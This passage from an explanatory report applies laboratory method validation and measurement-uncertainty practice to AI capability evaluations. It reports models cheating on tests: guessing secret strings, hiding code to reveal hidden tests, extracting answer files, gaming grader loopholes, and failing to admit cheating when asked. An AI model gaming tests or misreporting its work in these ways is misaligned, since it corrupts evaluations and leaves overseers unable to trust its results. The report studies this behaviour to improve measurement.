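CAISI's figures are lower bounds because its search could have missed cases, and they come from models available in 2025. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried, without success, to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models in that study and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. That rate is not directly comparable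 with CAISI's because AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, whether or not it solves the task. AISI also found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators cannot rely on asking the model.

Interference can also lower a score. A model may fail a task it has the skill to solve because a tool is missing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks. The paper also examines logs from τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, and concludes that errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused the test to understate leading models' performance by nearly 50 per cent. In that analysis, a task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all five attempts.

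Reading logs therefore serves much of the purpose of the chemist's independent method. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise treats it as quality control on a run of Cybench. Evaluators could copy the chemist's other checks too. A blank would be a task whose program has no flaw left in it, so that any "success" must come from a leak or a faulty grader. An evaluator could also plant a solution file in some tasks, wait for models to use it, and count how many of those cases its transcript search finds. This would measure how often the search misses such cases, a risk CAISI could only warn about.

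A chemist can separate another metal from the lead without changing how much lead there is, but removing interference from an AI evaluation can change what it measures. CAISI had allowed internet access so that models could install the software that tasks required. Cutting it off would stop them from looking up answers, but real attackers have internet access, so a test without it measures a somewhat different capability. Selectivity therefore carries over only with changes, and the evaluator has to state which sources of help count as part of the capability. Hamin and Edelman recommend standard rules for each set of tasks on what models may use.

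### Floors, ceilings and the 16-hour limit

A laboratory checks its working range by measuring samples at evenly spaced concentrations, from the lowest it expects to the highest. At the low end the signal disappears into background noise, and at the high end the instrument may stop responding in proportion to concentration. A set of evaluation tasks has similar limits. If a model solves none of the tasks, it may be just short of the required skill or far from it. If it solves all of them, the score gives only a lower limit on its ability. Evaluators call a set saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models, as in GPT-6 Astra's results with the Provider Adapter harness.

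METR's time horizon also has this problem, even though it is a length of time and has no maximum. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

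METR's estimates for recent models are uncertain because its suite has few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty considerably. Even so, no task is longer than 30 hours. If a model solves 28 of the 31 longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than nearly all of METR's tasks. The estimate of that length then depends on three failures and the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

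That assumption strongly affects the estimates. According to an analysis by METR (2026), the fitted curve is very sensitive to how well models do on very easy tasks. If a strong model unexpectedly fails a few of them, the curve flattens, so it crosses 80 per cent at too short a task length and 50 per cent at too long a one. Faults in easy tasks can therefore distort estimates of performance on hard ones. In the same analysis, other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

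When a sample is too concentrated to measure directly, chemists dilute it by a known factor, measure it again and multiply the result by that factor. An evaluator could weaken a strong model by cutting its budget or removing its tools, but nobody knows what factor to multiply the result by. The only real remedy is to add harder tasks, despite the cost of timing people on them.

The working range may also differ between kinds of task, just as a chemical method may need separate limits for river water and blood. METR (2026) found time horizons in mathematics close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower. A set of tasks that is too easy in one domain could therefore be far too hard in another. Working range carries over to AI evaluations without much trouble, and METR's 16-hour warning is a good example of how to state one. An evaluator with a fixed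 set of tasks could, for example, declare that it will not rank models that score above 90 per cent.

### Changing the set-up on purpose

A robust method gives much the same result when conditions change slightly. In chemistry, the usual changes are to temperature, acidity or the amount of a reagent. For an AI evaluation, the changes would include the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the provider that runs the model and the budget for each attempt.

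Published figures suggest that some of these changes have large effects. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding a missing tool frequently improves performance by more than 10 per cent, and that small gains in efficiency can make large differences to accuracy when a time limit interrupts the attempts. They also cite a 2026 study in which models' success on cyber tasks rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens used, across several orders of magnitude. A score that keeps rising with the token budget is not robust to it, so the definition of the measurand has to include the budget.

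Figures like these often come from evaluators who noticed a fault and repaired it, whereas laboratories would plan the changes in advance. Eurachem recommends the Plackett–Burman design, which tests seven conditions in eight experiments. Each condition has two levels, such as two prompt formats or two providers, and each experiment uses a different combination of levels. For each condition, the laboratory compares the average of the four experiments at one level with the average of the four at the other. For the invented cyber test, eight runs of 500 attempts (4,000 in total) would give a first estimate of how much each of seven settings affects the result.

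A Plackett–Burman design needs few runs because it assumes that conditions act more or less independently, and that assumption can fail badly for AI models. In ARC Prize's results for Astra, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the Provider Adapter. The average effect is 22.9 points, which is far from the result for either harness. An interaction this large would also bias the design's estimates for other settings. Evaluators would do better to test every combination of the settings they expect to interact, such as harness and effort, and use the Plackett–Burman design for the rest.

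A robustness study should also vary the analysis. METR did this by comparing curves fitted to data it already had, so it needed no new runs.

Minor changes are harder to define in AI evaluations. A chemist who varies the temperature by two degrees knows that routine work will involve such variations. An evaluator who changes the prompt may be testing the method's robustness or may have found a better way to elicit the capability. If the new prompt raises the score by ten points, a chemist validating a method would record a lack of robustness, while an evaluator trying to elicit the capability would adopt the prompt. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by finishing elicitation first and then varying only the details that a second evaluator might reasonably set differently.

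### The grader as an instrument

Language models that grade free-text answers make errors, as any instrument does. If people also grade a sample of the same answers, as the International Network recommends, the evaluator can estimate those errors and correct for them. However, Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reporting the uncorrected pass rate has become common practice.

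The correction needs two numbers from the human-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Epidemiologists have long used the same quantities to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Their formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, is:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

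Suppose the grader passes 40 per cent of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected pass rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. Counting answers gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers, about 333 are correct and 667 are wrong. The grader passes 90 per cent of the correct ones (300) and 15 per cent of the wrong ones (100), which gives the observed 400 passes, a quarter of them for wrong answers.

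The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the true specificity were 0.80, the corrected rate would be 0.29, and at 0.90 it would be 0.375. Estimating specificity to within about five percentage points requires roughly 200 answers that people have labelled wrong, and estimating sensitivity requires a separate set of correct answers. The method also assumes the human labels are correct, although experts may disagree about free-text answers.

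The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, measures the quality of the grader. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. J is more informative than the grader's rate of agreement with people. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, a grader that passes every answer agrees with people 90 per cent of the time, but its J is 0. A low J makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

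Fiedler measured J for graders of two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. With Mistral's Large model as the grader, J in mathematics was 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. In biology it was 0.09 and 0.38. At 0.09, the correction magnifies errors more than tenfold.

Reusing one calibration of a grader for different models can also mislead, because the grader may make different errors on each. In one MMLU-Pro comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, shared calibration was sometimes worse than no correction. The problem resembles the matrix effect in medical laboratories. Evaluators therefore need human labels for each new model, at least until they have evidence that the grader makes similar errors on the models.

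If people have labelled some of each model's answers, an evaluator can also use PPI++. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled answers and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's pass rates on the labelled and unlabelled answers. If the grader is poor, the method gives its verdicts less weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when J was low.

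Graders that follow fixed rules also need calibration. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 per cent. On CORE-Bench, another set of tasks, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which understated a model's result by 17 per cent. Gaming the grader causes the opposite error, since loopholes let wrong solutions pass and so lower specificity. A stronger model may find more loopholes, which is another reason to recalibrate a grader for each model.

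### Do evaluators set their targets in advance?

A laboratory needs to set performance targets before a validation study, because without them no result would count as failure. Eurachem lists several sources for these targets, including regulations, published standard methods, the performance of an existing method and the current state of the art. AI evaluators can rarely use the first two, because regulators and standards bodies have set few numerical limits for capability evaluations. The state of the art is a weak substitute, since using it may mean accepting whatever the method achieves. Evaluators would do better to base the target on the decision the evaluation informs. For example, if a ten-point error could change the verdict on a model, the method's error has to be smaller than ten points.

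The hypothetical evaluator might require sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.90, no successes on blank tasks, and a score change of at most five points from any setting in the robustness study. If the method missed one of these targets, the evaluator would revise the method and repeat the check on fresh tasks. Reusing the old tasks would repeat the mistake of tuning a prompt on the tasks used for scoring.

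Published evaluations show little sign of setting such limits in advance. The International Network describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start work with a model, as best practice. But an evaluator could preregister an evaluation that sets no limit on grader error or cheating. CAISI's study of cheating looked back at logs collected for other purposes, which is a good way to discover an interference but is not a validation study in Eurachem's sense. METR's 16-hour limit comes closer, because readers can use it to see which results to distrust. Setting limits in advance would take evaluators little effort, but it would sometimes require them to withhold a score.

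## How uncertain is a capability score?

An evaluator can hold its method to an error limit only if it can estimate the error. Laboratories estimate it with a method called the GUM, after JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). JCGM's older *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) gives the calculations and recounts the method's history. AI evaluators are now in roughly the same position as the national laboratories that BIPM surveyed in the late 1970s. Of the 32 laboratories surveyed, 21 had replied by early 1979, and almost all of those wanted a common way of expressing uncertainty, though they did not agree on what it should be.

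### How the GUM works

The laboratory starts by listing everything that could make its result differ from the true value. For the invented lead test, which gave 9.4 micrograms per litre, the list contains the certified solution, the pipettes, instrument drift and sampling. The laboratory then expresses the uncertainty from each source as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. JCGM distinguishes two ways to find it. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated measurements, such as the scatter of ten readings from one bottle. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as the certificate for the solution, the manufacturer's specification for the pipette or the technician's experience.

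To combine the sources, the laboratory adds their squares and takes the square root. It then multiplies by a coverage factor, k:

combined standard uncertainty: u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

expanded uncertainty: U = k × u

The coverage factor k is usually between 2 and 3. With k = 2, the range from U below the result to U above it should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time, if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. This short form of the equation assumes that the sources of error are independent and that each shifts the result one for one. Otherwise, the laboratory gives each source a weight and adds terms for sources that are correlated.

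Suppose the solution, the pipettes and the drift each contribute 0.1 to the uncertainty of the lead result, and sampling contributes 0.36. The squares add up to about 0.16, so the combined standard uncertainty is 0.40 and the expanded uncertainty is 0.80, as in the invented report. Squaring makes the largest source dominate, so eliminating all three smaller sources would only reduce the expanded uncertainty from 0.80 to 0.72.

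A laboratory that knows its result is biased must correct the result before calculating its uncertainty, and then include the uncertainty of the correction with the other sources. The stated uncertainty does not cover blunders such as a misread label. If a harness crashes on ten tasks, the evaluator has to repair it and rerun those tasks, because a wider interval would not correct the score.

### What clause 7.6.3 allows

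Clause 7.6.3 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to evaluate uncertainty but does not require a full GUM calculation. Where the test method precludes a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory may estimate uncertainty from the principles of the method or from practical experience with it. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a lighter duty than that of calibration laboratories, which must follow the GUM. About 65,000 accredited testing laboratories work under the lighter rule, so an AI evaluator that cannot model every source of error would not be unusual.

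For tests that give a yes or no, ILAC says a laboratory may state the probability of a false positive or a false negative instead of an interval. If the laboratory measures a number but reports only pass or fail, it still has to evaluate the uncertainty of the number. Reports should normally give an expanded uncertainty for about 95 per cent coverage, to at most two significant digits, and state the coverage factor k.

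ILAC also suggests that accreditation bodies encourage a disclaimer when a laboratory cannot reasonably evaluate some source of uncertainty, such as a statement that the expanded uncertainty does not include sampling. An AI evaluator could write the same about elicitation. However, JCGM warns against omitting any source that contributes meaningfully, because doing so can break a traceability chain or lead to a wrong decision about whether something meets a limit. A disclaimer is harmless when the omitted source is small, but elicitation may well be the largest source, and then the printed interval would mislead anyone who skipped the disclaimer.

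### Six sources of uncertainty in an AI score

| Source | Why the score could have been different | How an evaluator can estimate the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model chooses its words partly at random | Repeat each task |
| Serving | The provider's computers process the same request slightly differently each time | Repeat each task, preferably on several days |
| Choice of tasks | Other tasks of the same kind would be easier or harder | Compare pass rates between tasks |
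| Grader error | The grader passes wrong answers and fails correct ones | Have people label a sample |
| Analysis choices | Another scoring rule, curve or exclusion would be equally defensible | Repeat the analysis with each choice |
| Elicitation | A better prompt, tool or budget would raise the score | Mostly judgement, informed by past gains |

Scores still vary at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps seven digits, adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 and then subtracting 10,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.4. Providers process many customers' requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the servers are and can change the order of the arithmetic. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding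 difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batch size as the most common cause of differences between repeated runs. In its tests of OpenAI's service, outputs rarely diverged across thousands of completions with fixed random seeds, and did so at a small number of token positions. Even rare divergence may matter in tasks with many steps, since one different command early on can change the rest of the attempt. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, also traced the problem to batching, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that specially written software can produce outputs identical to the last bit. An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could therefore remove this source of variation, while one that tests a model through the developer's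 service has to measure it.

The effect of non-determinism varies a lot in size. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy differed by up to 15 per cent between repeated runs at temperature zero. The wording of the answers varied far more than the answers themselves. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities models assign to tokens on several kinds of processor and with several batch sizes. The effect was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost absent near 0 or 1. It was similar across models, so it is unlikely to explain a gap between two models' scores.

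*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the largest data set on agents (models that work through a task in many steps with tools), with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and their standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. On this evidence, the improvements of two or three points that developers often announce could be noise.

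A standard deviation of 1.5 points is about what chance would produce on 500 tasks if the model's pass rate on many of them were well away from 0 and 1. The figure is therefore plausible, but it depends on the model and the tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range is not universal, and that evaluators should estimate the spread in their own set-up before they call a small gain an improvement.

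The effect of analysis choices is harder to see because they leave no scatter in the data. METR's comparison of curves, described earlier, is one way to measure it. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of papers on one narrow class of models, found at least 7 papers in which researchers made choices about the design, the metric or a threshold after they had evaluated the model. In one, repeatedly redesigning the inputs raised a correlation score from 0.576 to 0.797. An interval around the final score would reflect only the last design.

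### Are the tasks fixed or a sample?

The hypothetical evaluator may want to know only about its 50 tasks, or it may be using them as a sample of a larger set of tasks. The uncertainty in its score is very different in the two cases, even though the data are the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, took the second view. He asked readers to imagine that the questions in an evaluation came at random from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates the model's average on the whole population, and its variance has two parts. One comes from the luck of which questions the evaluator drew, and the other from the model's inconsistency on each question. For n tasks with K attempts at each:

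standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ K) ÷ n]

More attempts per task reduce only the variance within tasks. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, making two attempts instead of one removes a third of the total variance and making six removes five ninths, but no number of attempts removes more than two thirds.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual calculation, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for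 benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular set of questions without significant evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

This gives quite different answers for 50 tasks with 5 attempts each. Suppose the model succeeds in 40 per cent of the 250 attempts, and its true pass rate varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.35, so that it nearly always fails some tasks and nearly always passes others. The variance between tasks is 0.35², or 0.1225. The total variance of a single attempt is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.1175 within tasks.

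- If the 50 tasks are a sample, the standard error is √[(0.1225 + 0.1175 ÷ 5) ÷ 50] = 0.054.
- If the tasks are fixed, the variance between them drops out, and the standard error is √[(0.1175 ÷ 5) ÷ 50] = 0.022.
- If the evaluator treats all 250 attempts as independent, it gets √(0.24 ÷ 250) = 0.031.

The last figure is wrong for both questions. It would be right for 250 different tasks with one attempt each, but five attempts at the same task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks. Evaluators can easily make this mistake because the formula is the one most people learn for a percentage.

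The previous sections defined the measurand as the success rate on a list of named tasks. An evaluator that keeps to that definition may use 0.022, but its customer probably wants to know about program flaws in general, for which 0.054 is the relevant number.

Even a standard error of 0.054 may be too small. The calculation treats the tasks as independent draws, but a few engineers probably wrote them, and several tasks may share one application. Miller calls such groups clusters. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. If the 50 invented tasks came from 10 applications with five flaws each, and the model did equally well on every flaw in an application, the standard error would be about 0.11. No formula can correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, such as one whose writers avoided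 flaws that take days to find.

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to reduce noise, but Miller advises against it. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts cannot reduce the variance between questions. The model may also behave differently at the lower temperature than it does for customers.

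The choice of tasks matters less in a comparison between two models. The same tasks are usually hard for both, so much of the luck in the choice cancels if the evaluator compares their scores task by task. In one of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

Variation between runs can also be a finding in itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats it as a property of the system, because users care whether the same request will succeed twice. NIST separates variation between runs from variation between questions with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. It applied the technique to 22 models on three sets of questions. The models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of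 logic puzzles. Their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions. The technique also gave narrower intervals than the simpler methods, but it relies on more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

### A budget for one score

Metrologists call the full list of sources of uncertainty and their sizes an uncertainty budget. To complete the budget for the invented evaluation, suppose that a language model graded the answers and the evaluator used human labels to correct the grader's known bias. Suppose also that this correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.03.

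Elicitation needs a Type B evaluation. The evaluator believes that more work on prompts and tools would have raised the score by between 0 and 0.15, and has no reason to prefer any value in that range. This gives a uniform distribution with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.15/√12 = 0.043. Since the evaluator expects the observed score to be too low, the GUM's rule about known bias applies, and the best estimate becomes 0.40 + 0.075 = 0.475.

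| Source | Type of evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and attempts (tasks as a sample) | A | 0.054 | 51% |
| Grader | A | 0.030 | 16% |
| Elicitation | B | 0.043 | 33% |
| Combined | | 0.075 | |

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 0.15, so the model's success rate probably lies between about 0.32 and 0.63. The evaluator would report 0.48 ± 0.15, rounded to two digits. The first row already includes serving noise as part of the scatter between attempts, provided the attempts are spread over enough time for server load to vary. The budget has no row for analysis choices, on the assumption that the evaluator fixed the scoring rule in advance.

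From the same 250 attempts, another evaluator could report 0.40 ± 0.07 by treating the tasks as fixed and leaving out uncertainty from elicitation, because its measurand specifies the prompt and harness. Neither evaluator has made a mistake, because the first estimated how well the model could do on tasks of this kind with better elicitation, and the second estimated how well it did on these tasks with this set-up. A reader who sees only the two numbers would think the evaluators disagree about the model.

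The budget also shows that adding tasks reduces uncertainty more than adding attempts per task. Raising the number of attempts per task from 5 to 20 would cost four times as much and reduce the first row only from 0.054 to 0.051. Using the same 1,000 attempts for 200 tasks with 5 attempts each would reduce it to 0.027. Even then, the combined uncertainty would be 0.059, because the grader and elicitation rows would not change.

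The 0.15 is the weakest number in the budget. JCGM expects a Type B evaluation to draw on fairly reliable information, such as a calibration certificate, and an evaluator's guess about prompts it never tried is much less reliable. If the true range were 0 to 0.30, the result would be 0.55 ± 0.21. An evaluator should say where its range came from and show how the result changes with it. The next section covers how to support such a bound with evidence. A guess that readers can see and dispute is better than leaving the row out, which amounts to assuming that the elicitation was perfect.

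### Eleven hours or 270

Some doubt about a score has nothing to do with scatter. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

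| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The intervals come from the limited number of tasks and attempts. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and far longer than the longest task in METR's suite. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

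More attempts would narrow each interval, and attempts without cheating on the long tasks would make the middle estimate much more useful. The three estimates would still differ, because each treatment of cheating measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes tasks within the rules, given that it sometimes breaks them. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Discarding those attempts is meant to measure how the model performs when it follows the rules, but the result may be distorted if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

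Metrologists call this problem incomplete definition of the measurand. JCGM's example is a steel bar nominally one metre long. A laboratory can ignore the bar's temperature when measuring to the nearest millimetre, but must specify one when measuring to the nearest micrometre, because steel expands by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for each degree. Repeating the measurement doesn't settle which temperature the customer meant. Similarly, how cheating was treated mattered little for older models that seldom cheated, but with Sol it became the largest source of uncertainty.

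Under the GUM, a laboratory can include incomplete definition as a source of uncertainty. Here that would give an interval from about 5 hours to more than 270, which would reflect the uncertainty but be too wide to be much use. METR could also define the measurand by its standard rule and report 11.3 hours, with the interval of 5 to 40, as a legitimate method-defined result. METR instead declined to call any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. That seems right, because a cheating attempt scored as a failure shows little about whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

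METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often do evaluators report uncertainty?

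Nobody appears to have published a recent count of how many capability evaluations of frontier models report uncertainty. The nearest is in the review *Typed Decision Models*, where 12 of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their headline results. According to the review, such faults may not be specific to that research, but the papers cover a narrow subject and a short period, so the count is at best a hint about the wider field. In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. He cited the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception, but judged some of its intervals too narrow and others too wide.

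*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collects published results into a common record, may provide better data. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in what developers and others report. A count of the results reported with an uncertainty would be a natural addition.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations in AI developers' model reports, requires at least a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, a report must also give the number of runs per model. This is close to ILAC's advice to state k and the coverage, but it concerns only statistical uncertainty. The invented evaluator could meet the minimum by reporting 0.40 with a standard error of 0.022, without saying whether it treated the tasks as fixed and without including any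 uncertainty from elicitation.

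## How can a method be validated when results depend on elicitation?

Running more attempts reduces the random error in a score but doesn't correct for a bad prompt or harness. If a model could solve half of the tasks with good tools but the evaluator's harness lets it solve only 40 per cent, its average score will approach 40 per cent as the number of attempts grows. Evaluators call this shortfall the elicitation gap.

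Elicitation errors nearly always lower the score, unlike random errors, which fall on both sides of the true value and partly cancel. A missing tool can hide a skill, but a clear prompt cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. A legitimate success therefore proves that the model can do the task, while no number of failures proves that it would also fail with a better set-up.

Several small shortfalls also build up faster than several small random errors. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example with nine settings, including the tools, the harness and the reasoning mode. If each setting lets the model show 95 per cent of what it could, and the settings act independently, the model shows 63 per cent overall. Nine independent random errors of 5 per cent would combine to about 15 per cent, in either direction. The paper acknowledges that independence is a simplification,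 because a good choice for one setting can make up for a poor choice elsewhere. Its audit of academic papers found that only 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about a capability is really a claim about one test configuration.

That is enough for a customer whose measurand includes the set-up. But a customer who asks about danger usually wants to know what someone else could get the model to do, perhaps with better tools and more patience. To validate a method for that use, the evaluator needs evidence that its elicitation was good enough.

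### Tuning on some tasks, scoring on others

The invented cyber evaluator followed the International Network's guide and kept 50 of its 200 tasks for the final score. The guide refers readers to AISI for details of this split.

Suppose the evaluator ignores the split, tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks with one attempt per task, and reports the best result. Suppose also that the model succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts with any of the prompts. With the within-task variance calculated earlier (0.1175), chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of √(0.1175 ÷ 50), or 0.048. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator would report about 49 per cent. On 50 fresh tasks, the same prompt would score about 40 per cent.

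A prompt can also do better on the tuning tasks for a reason that does not apply to other tasks. If six of the tuning tasks have a flaw in the login page, advice to look at login pages first will help on those six and perhaps nowhere else. Testing the prompt on new tasks exposes this too.

The split reduces precision, since scoring on all 200 tasks would halve the standard error. The Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the tasks. An evaluator with 2,000 tasks could tune on 150 and score on most of the rest.

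Evaluators should also log every change to the set-up, with the reason for it and its effect on the score, and record the settings they discarded. An assessor could use this log to find the number of prompts tried, which determines the inflation in the example above. The log would also show whether the evaluator put more effort into some models than others. The Network wants the same scoring for every model but accepts different prompts where the aim is to find each model's best performance. If an evaluator spends a month tuning one model and two days on its rival, part of the gap between their scores comes from the extra tuning.

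AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for the institute's researchers. They establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leakage between tuning and scoring data. They fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques. They also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them. These steps make an elicitation experiment easier to reproduce, but a team can complete them all and still miss a technique that would raise the score substantially.

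### How much do larger budgets add?

Older work on improvements after training found that the better techniques raised performance by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The best recent measurements of the elicitation gap concern the token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) reports tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company, in which models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a compaction tool. Models released since November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

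Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. The budget doubles a little over four and a half times across that range, so each doubling adds about five points. If the pattern held, doubling again to 100 million would add about five more. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

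A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, explains why the gains arrive so smoothly. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator may read those failures as a lack of skill. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the cyber time horizon of the strongest models, here the task length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI account.

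The gains are much smaller in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity:

| Tasks | Usual budget per attempt | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
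| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two software sets gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench gained little despite a 600-fold increase, perhaps because a model can run code to see whether it works but has few ways to check medical advice as it goes. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

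The study also let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. An attacker gets this feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone asking a model a hard question usually doesn't know which of its answers to believe, so the larger gain is weak evidence about that use. An evaluation therefore has to specify what feedback the model gets during an attempt, even if the budget is unlimited.

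Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so an evaluator that validated a 2-million-token budget on last year's models cannot assume it is enough for this year's.

### When has the evaluator done enough?

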